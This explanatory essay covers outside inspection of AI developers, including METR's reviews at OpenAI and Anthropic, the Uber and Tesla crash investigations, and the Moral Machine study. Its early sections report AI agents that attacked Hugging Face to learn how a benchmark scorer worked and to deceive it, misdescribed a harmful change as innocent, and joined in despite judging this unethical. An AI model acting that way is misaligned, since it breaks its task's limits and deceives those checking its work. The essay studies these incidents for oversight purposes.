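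The AI models used to read the transcripts could also give misleading accounts of them. In one case, an agent had proposed a harmful change to a Hugging Face project and described it as an innocent one. A model's summary of that transcript did not make the deception clear. The investigators had a second model check the summary, and its response suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. They saw no sign that either model was deliberately protecting the agent.

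GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title as the report. Several readers objected to this in comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One accepted that the method might be fine for now, but argued that it would fail badly if the models really were scheming together. This is a serious objection. An inspector could reduce the risk by having another company's model read the same transcripts and comparing the answers, if the first company agreed to share its records externally or let the other model run on its premises.

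### Why the agents did it

The chains of thought let the investigators determine what the agents were trying to do, which outsiders could not. An obvious guess would be that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark answers. Hugging Face's own logs could have shown what the agents looked at, but would not have established why.

The investigators concluded that most of the agents wanted to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of faults that the benchmark's makers had not noticed. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer anyway. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer reached by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

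The agents were wrong about this. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not run that check, and the agents' first, simple cheat would have worked. The investigators could see the mistake only because they had both the agents' reasoning and OpenAI's account of how it had set up the test.

Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because they thought the information would help the group and because they were inclined to help other agents.

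Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that almost all the deception was aimed at the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding comes from a search by the same imperfect classifiers, and an agent that hid its motives from people might also leave them out of its chain of thought.

The behaviour also shows why a test may not reliably predict what a model will do elsewhere. The agents chose their actions to suit a largely imagined scorer. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has found more generally that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. An inspector who questions a model may therefore not see how it behaves with other people. Records of what agents did when nobody was testing their honesty, such as the transcripts OpenAI handed over, partly avoid this problem.

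### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into either. The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat were adequate.

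The investigators also could not use the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI calls its internal "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. The most informative test would have been to run the same agents again on tasks that they could complete honestly, much as the Rotterdam journalists changed one trait at a time in their tests. If the agents had then left Hugging Face alone, that would have been strong evidence that the impossible tasks had triggered the behaviour. Without the model, the investigators could only infer this from what the agents had written.

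OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It used this power fairly lightly. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, which paraphrases the rest. It also withheld some figures, such as the length of the transcripts. OpenAI said it did this to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out.

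The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can see which passages OpenAI had them paraphrase, but can't tell whether the investigators left anything out themselves.

Commenters on LessWrong were divided. One said that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite the same people again. Several thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data when it did not have to.

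The narrow scope seems more damaging than the redactions, which removed some descriptive detail and some numbers. The scope excluded the questions whose answers would help to prevent another attack: how training had produced the behaviour, and why OpenAI's safeguards had missed it. OpenAI partly addressed these questions in its own 37-page report, published the same day, but METR did not see that report beforehand and had no role in checking it.

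### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

In its second review, METR examined whether AI was helping Anthropic build better AI faster. If it is, each new model could shorten the wait for the next, and governments and companies would have less time to prepare. Outsiders have trouble measuring this because a company's best models, and the records of how it made them, are not public.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

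*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the records it saw at Anthropic. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power Anthropic used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own studies of how much AI speeds up its work. METR also saw staff numbers and employee surveys. The list does not include training data, which would have been of little use to METR because it was studying how quickly the models improved.

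METR had a great deal of outside-the-box access, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not move freely through Anthropic's internal systems or use the company's unreleased models without restriction.

METR's main public measurement uses an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

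acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise in score before.

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, which would mean that a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. For example, scores that had been rising by 10 points a year would rise by 19. The estimate depends, however, on which models and methods are used.

| Basis for the estimate | Acceleration |
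|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

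METR then tried to work out what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power could not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. On the simplest reading, an acceleration of 1.9 means that progress is 90% faster than before, and AI would account for 72 percentage points of that increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.18 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious obstacle that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

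All this applies to tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Most benchmark tasks are of this kind, but real research often isn't, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

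METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt, who worked on the OpenAI investigation, had predicted a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The review is more credible because its conclusion went against what people close to METR had believed.

### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had already published its own view in an August risk report. METR also received the private version of the report and could compare the two.

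*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differed. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

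The public statement was true, since the estimate was 1.97. But readers would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to 2, or how unsure Anthropic was about it. The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

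Testing the models from outside would not have revealed that the two documents differed. Someone had to be able to read both and be free to report the difference.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic and OpenAI could both remove any non-public information, but Anthropic removed much more. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

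That reason has merit, because anyone worried that AI is advancing too fast should not want a public report to teach every developer how to go faster. But the same details are commercially valuable to Anthropic, and a reader can't tell which concern led to a particular cut.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some of the omitted items were hard to describe without revealing them. Anthropic did not restrict METR's highest-level conclusions about risk.

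The public knows METR's conclusion, but much of the support for it is missing. The remaining numbers are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so anyone who accepts METR's estimate of about a doubling is partly trusting its judgement of things that only METR and Anthropic have seen. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so its finding of no obvious obstacle to faster progress is particularly hard to check.

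Mowshowitz thinks the hidden evidence supports a stronger case than the one METR was allowed to make in its published estimates. He may be right, but METR is more cautious. It says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Even if it was the most informative evidence available, it may not have pointed firmly in one direction.

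Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they are worth accepting to have the report at all. This seems fair for a first attempt, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement, because a company could get used to publishing favourable conclusions with the evidence redacted, and readers could not tell a careful review from a lenient one.

### Whether evaluators inside a company can be independent

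In September 2026, while METR was working in Anthropic's offices, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the other companies.

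In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators needed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

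The proposal to include training would fill a gap in both of METR's reviews. An evaluator who could examine how a company trains its models might be able to investigate why agents learned to help each other cheat. Amodei does not say in his summary whether evaluators could also examine the training data.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. The essay makes four main objections:

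- **Personal ties.** METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. Rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with close personal connections to a client.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is what those companies sell. Gyges also traces some of METR's past funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though part of this chain is suspicion and Gyges says so.
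- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.
- **Authority.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank cannot send its supervisor home.

The strongest objection is that METR lacks authority, and it defeats the comparison with banks. A bank supervisor works for the government and can use the law if a bank refuses to cooperate. METR can only complain in public, and Anthropic's redactions can limit how much detail it gives. The passage Gyges quotes from Amodei would not change this, because it describes what companies should commit to but not what would happen if they broke the commitment.

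The objection about money is weaker than it looks. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models is less than 1% of that. METR could probably afford to pay for what it uses, which would remove an easy criticism. But it would still depend on the companies, because it cannot buy permission to work inside them.

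The November review, published after Gyges wrote, is some evidence against Gyges's flat no. METR contradicted Anthropic on an important point by saying that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold, and it showed that the public risk report was less complete than the private one. A captured evaluator would have had strong reason to let both pass. But the review shows only that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic was willing to let it. It gives no assurance about a finding that would hurt the company far more, such as a reason to delay a major release.

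Some of these problems have practical remedies. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, and that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers. A contract could also fix the length of the evaluators' stay in advance, so that the company could not cut it short over an unwelcome report, and send disputes over redactions to a neutral third party allowed to see the whole text.

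### Keeping the companies' secrets

Companies also have a legitimate worry that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak, above all a model's weights.

METR (2026) reported in a security update that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

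Inspectors can avoid much of this risk by working on the company's premises, as the publishers' experts did when they searched OpenAI's training data. But the company then controls their tools, how long they have and what they can take away. At OpenAI, the investigators could not get through the transcripts efficiently until the company raised the limits on how fast they could use its models.

### A scale for comparing audits

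"Independent review" can mean anything from a week of prompting a chatbot to three months inside the company that developed it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes regular audits of the leading developers and a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence each audit deserves.

At Level 1, auditors examine a particular system with limited time and access, much as outside testers already do. Higher levels require deeper access to confidential information and justify more confidence in the result. At Level 4, checks are continuous and strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Governments might need that much certainty before relying on an international agreement about AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as the near-term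 goal for the most advanced ones.

METR's two reviews belong in the lower part of this scale, even though METR saw much more than most outside testers do. Both reviews had an end date and relied on records that the company had chosen and supplied. The investigators at OpenAI did check that their final set of transcripts was nearly complete, which is a step towards the higher levels, but they were checking for gaps left by a company that was trying to help. An auditor at Level 4 would have to assume that the company might be hiding something, and would need a way to find records that nobody had mentioned.

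The scale would be useful to readers even if no audit reached the top level, because a company could not easily present a Level 1 audit as the kind of scrutiny a bank receives. The scale would also give companies a reason to offer more access, since they could advertise the higher level.

### What the law requires

METR's work at both companies was voluntary, and American law does little to make such reviews mandatory. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 promises outside audits but does not define an independent assessor, so it leaves open whether an evaluator with METR's ties to the industry, or far closer ones, would qualify. Bills that would go further are still pending in Congress.

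One commenter on the OpenAI investigation wanted a law requiring companies to open their records to a neutral body after any incident above a certain level of severity. The body would have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, so OpenAI could not have chosen which week the investigators examined.

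Congress could already subpoena Anthropic to see what it removed from METR's report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should read the full report. A committee could read it in private, which would meet Anthropic's concern about helping its competitors and let someone other than METR judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

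## The 2018 Uber crash: what investigators found in a driverless car

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated a death caused partly by AI software. One commenter on METR's OpenAI investigation held up the board as a model for investigating AI incidents. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. The board published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

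### The board's powers and Uber's records

Congress requires the board to find the probable cause of transport accidents and recommend ways to prevent others. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot punish anyone or enforce its recommendations. It does not assign legal liability, and people suing for damages may not use its reports as evidence. This makes it less risky for a company to cooperate, although a court can still order it to produce the underlying records.

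The board brings the organisations involved in an accident into the investigation as "parties", which in this case were Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that studied the software consisted of one NTSB investigator, one Volvo adviser and Noah Zych, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group. Zych also sat on the group that studied Uber's operations, according to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

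Uber had a conflict of interest in helping to investigate itself, but outsiders would have struggled to interpret the logs without someone who knew the system. The board alone decides on the cause, and it criticized Uber harshly in its final report, so the company's involvement doesn't seem to have softened the findings much.

Uber gave investigators recordings of the whole trip, including 39 minutes on public roads. The recordings contained sensor data, the software's decisions, video from inside and outside the car, and data from the tablet the operator used to report problems. At the investigators' request, Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor data. The investigators compared Uber's logs with data from Volvo's own recorders, and the figures for the car's movement agreed. They could not use Volvo's data to confirm how Uber's software had interpreted the car's surroundings, so they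 relied on Uber's data for that.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted where it would go. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
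|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
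| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The predictions were wrong mainly because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label. With no record of the object's movement, the software either treated it as stationary or assumed it would move as objects of that type usually do. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. As a result, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path until she was already there.

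The board's measurements are enough for a rough check of what her past positions could have revealed. When the radar detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central reservation. She entered the left lane, about 19.8 feet from that kerb, 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at roughly 5.8 feet per second. The car was then 3.9 seconds away. If she kept going at the same speed, her distance from the kerb when the car arrived would be

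19.8 + 5.8 × 3.9 ≈ 42 feet.

The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet, so this simple calculation predicts the collision nearly four seconds before it happened. Real software has to handle noisier measurements, but Uber's software had the positions and did not use them.

### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The board found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". When the software recognised a pedestrian, it could treat that person as intending to cross only if they were near a crosswalk.

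The software could still have predicted such a crossing from her observed speed if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian. It never gave her that label, so she benefited from neither the assumption nor the tracking.

Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they routinely met real ones. Its cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times. An inspector who compared the operators' training with the software's design before the crash might have noticed that the software did not account for jaywalkers.

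### The delay before braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this second began. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

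The delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained, but removing it alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching that maximum would have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Braking within those limits for the full 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph, so the software needed to predict her path earlier to avoid hitting her.

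Uber later removed the delay, raised the second limit to 20 and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It then ran a newer version on the data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible because her path was predictable so early. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle an unfamiliar danger.

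### The operator, the company and the state

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, almost exactly the period when the sensors were tracking Herzberg. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

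The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who also served as safety manager, had no experience in safety management. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the video. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

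Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

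The board also blamed Arizona's weak oversight. The state did not ask companies to apply for permission to test, and it imposed no conditions beyond those for ordinary cars if a person was on board. Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have affected, was another contributing factor.

Green's *Death By Uber 4* objects to naming the operator as the cause. It argues that anyone would lose vigilance after completing the same route without trouble 72 times, and that the board's term for this, "automation complacency", puts the fault in the person's head. The board's report partly supports this argument, since it calls people "very poor" at watching automated systems for failures. But this operator was streaming a television show against company rules, which is worse than letting her attention drift. The findings about Uber matter more for preventing another crash, because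 replacing one operator would have left the software and the lack of supervision unchanged.

### What each kind of evidence could establish

Investigators needed the software's logs to reconstruct the timeline. No witness could have known that the label had kept changing, and the car's failure to brake would have looked the same from outside if the sensors had missed Herzberg completely. To explain the pattern, investigators also needed to know how the software worked, including the rule about past positions and the delay.

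Uber supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the video of operators, and company records confirmed this.

Interviews alone could have misled investigators. The operator said that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a programme throughout the drive.

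The car's video could also mislead. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, police placed an officer in similar dark clothes at the scene with a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car slowly towards her, could see her from 637 feet away.

The investigators do not mention examining the training data or running Uber's software themselves. The training data might have helped explain why the software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, perhaps because it had learned from too few similar examples. The board did not pursue this question. It treated recognition mistakes as normal for an experimental system and asked why Uber had so little protection against them.

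Uber's engineers had designed the delay and the loss of past positions into the system, so the training data would not have revealed them. Either could have caused trouble however good the data was. The software failed to predict where one person was walking. The logs did not show it choosing between victims, as in the moral dilemmas about driverless cars.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a dispute over crash data

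The board did not have to establish whether Uber's logs existed. That question did arise about the data in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over another fatal crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

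The Spokesman-Review explains that the plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras had detected. Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs had a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer, so they took it to greentheonly, a hacker experienced in recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025).

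Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reported that the car uploaded the file within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Electrek accuses Tesla of misleading the police and the plaintiffs for years. Tesla's side denies hiding anything and says it didn't think it had the data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* quotes a remark calling the discovery "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

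Deleting a local copy after an upload could be routine. Tesla's failure to find the copy it had received is harder to explain, since the company controlled the server and knew how its cars sent data. Tesla may have been incompetent rather than deceitful, but either way the court would not have seen the evidence if the plaintiffs had relied on the company's word.

Tesla blamed the crash on McGee, who admitted that he had been distracted. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and done more to keep them attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The hacker used the recovered data to make a video of what Autopilot had detected. The video showed Autopilot plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle.

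In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports. Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict, and the case is now before a federal appeals court.

In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The limit would reduce the punitive damages to $127.5 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending that month.

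The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla because they had a copy of the car's computer. People harmed by a chatbot usually have no equivalent, since the company keeps the detailed logs on its own servers.

### What companies must now report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, has required manufacturers and operators it has identified to report certain crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers both driverless systems and "Level 2" systems such as Autopilot, which need constant supervision. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to a 2026 NHTSA filing.

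A company must report a sufficiently serious crash on a public road if its system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists deaths, injuries that require hospital treatment and air bag deployments among the triggers. Hitting a pedestrian also counts. The 30-second rule matters because a system may switch off just before impact. In Tempe, the operator disengaged Uber's software 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so a rule that covered only systems active at the moment of impact would not have applied to the crash.

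The 2025 version relaxed the crash reporting requirements for Level 2 cars. Companies no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. If a car on Autopilot hits a barrier without injuring anyone or setting off an air bag, Tesla doesn't have to report it. This saves companies paperwork, but a minor crash can reveal the same fault as a fatal one. In 2026 NHTSA sought comments on extending and modifying the requirements, and Consumer Reports (2026) responded in May.

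These reports alert the regulator to a crash, but explaining the crash still takes an investigation with access to logs and staff. They also come too late to stop a badly planned test. After the Tempe crash, the board recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate each one. In July 2026, BTW Media (2026) still listed this among the gaps in oversight. The board also recommended that Uber finish building a proper safety management system, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists that recommendation as closed. The board closed it in April 2024, after Uber had sold its self-driving business.

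## The Moral Machine: thought experiments about driverless cars compared with inspection

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has focused mostly on whom a car should save when it cannot save everyone, although the logs from the Tempe crash did not show Uber's software making such a choice. The best-known attempt to study this question is the Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of opinions on it. Thought experiments of this kind concern what a machine ought to do, while inspectors try to find out what it does and why. The experiments might therefore supply something that inspection lacks, or they might just draw attention away from faults that inspectors could find.

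### From the trolley to the car

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think pulling the switch is acceptable. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this is wrong, although it also kills one person and saves five.

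Philosophers mainly want to explain why people judge the two cases differently. Foot's explanation was that a duty not to harm people usually outweighs a duty to help them. She was writing about abortion, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) explains that trolleys were useful because readers had fewer fixed opinions about them.

In the version for driverless cars, the brakes fail as a car approaches five pedestrians. It can carry on and kill them, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. A human driver would have to react in a split second, but a car's developers can think about the problem beforehand. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) argue in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that developers can therefore program a car to do what people would prefer on reflection, which may be better than what a frightened driver would do.

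### How the Moral Machine worked

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other universities put the Moral Machine online in June 2016. By December 2017 it had recorded 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018).

Each dilemma showed a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of a session's 13 dilemmas.

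The website had 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog, and it put between one and five on each side. Two dilemmas in every session tested each of six factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status. The remaining dilemma was completely random. In the 12 test dilemmas, the website also varied three other things at random:

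- which group would die if the car stayed on course (two possibilities)
- whether both groups were pedestrians or one of them was in the car (three possibilities)
- whether a group was crossing legally, illegally or without any signal (three possibilities)

There were 1,421,927 ways to combine the characters. Multiplying by 2 × 3 × 3 gives about 26 million different dilemmas.

The random variation let the researchers separate one factor from another. Suppose people save a boy who is crossing legally and let an elderly man who is jaywalking die. They might care about age or about the law. Over millions of dilemmas, however, young characters cross legally about as often as old ones, so the effect of the law cancels out. The researchers could then calculate

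effect of age = share of cases in which people spared the young − share in which they spared the old.

The result was 0.49. People had to spare one side or the other, so the two shares add up to 1. They therefore spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. An effect of zero would mean that age made no difference on average.

### What people chose

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People were most likely to spare a baby, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog. They also tended to favour women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

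The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants each by similarity of preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

Most countries had the same preferences on most questions, but to different degrees. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women.

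Some of these differences correlated with other facts about the countries. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and people in countries with more economic inequality treated executives and homeless people more unequally. The correlations were moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.5, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to know what caused them.

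### Who took part, and what the results were for

The participants were self-selected, and those who filled in an optional survey were mostly men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education, the direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for a small preference concerning passengers and pedestrians.

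Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as whatever makes a person want to play a game about fatal crashes. The enormous sample doesn't correct for them either. The standard error for the effect of age was only 0.0008, but that measures chance variation among the kind of people who visited the website, not how they differ from everyone else.

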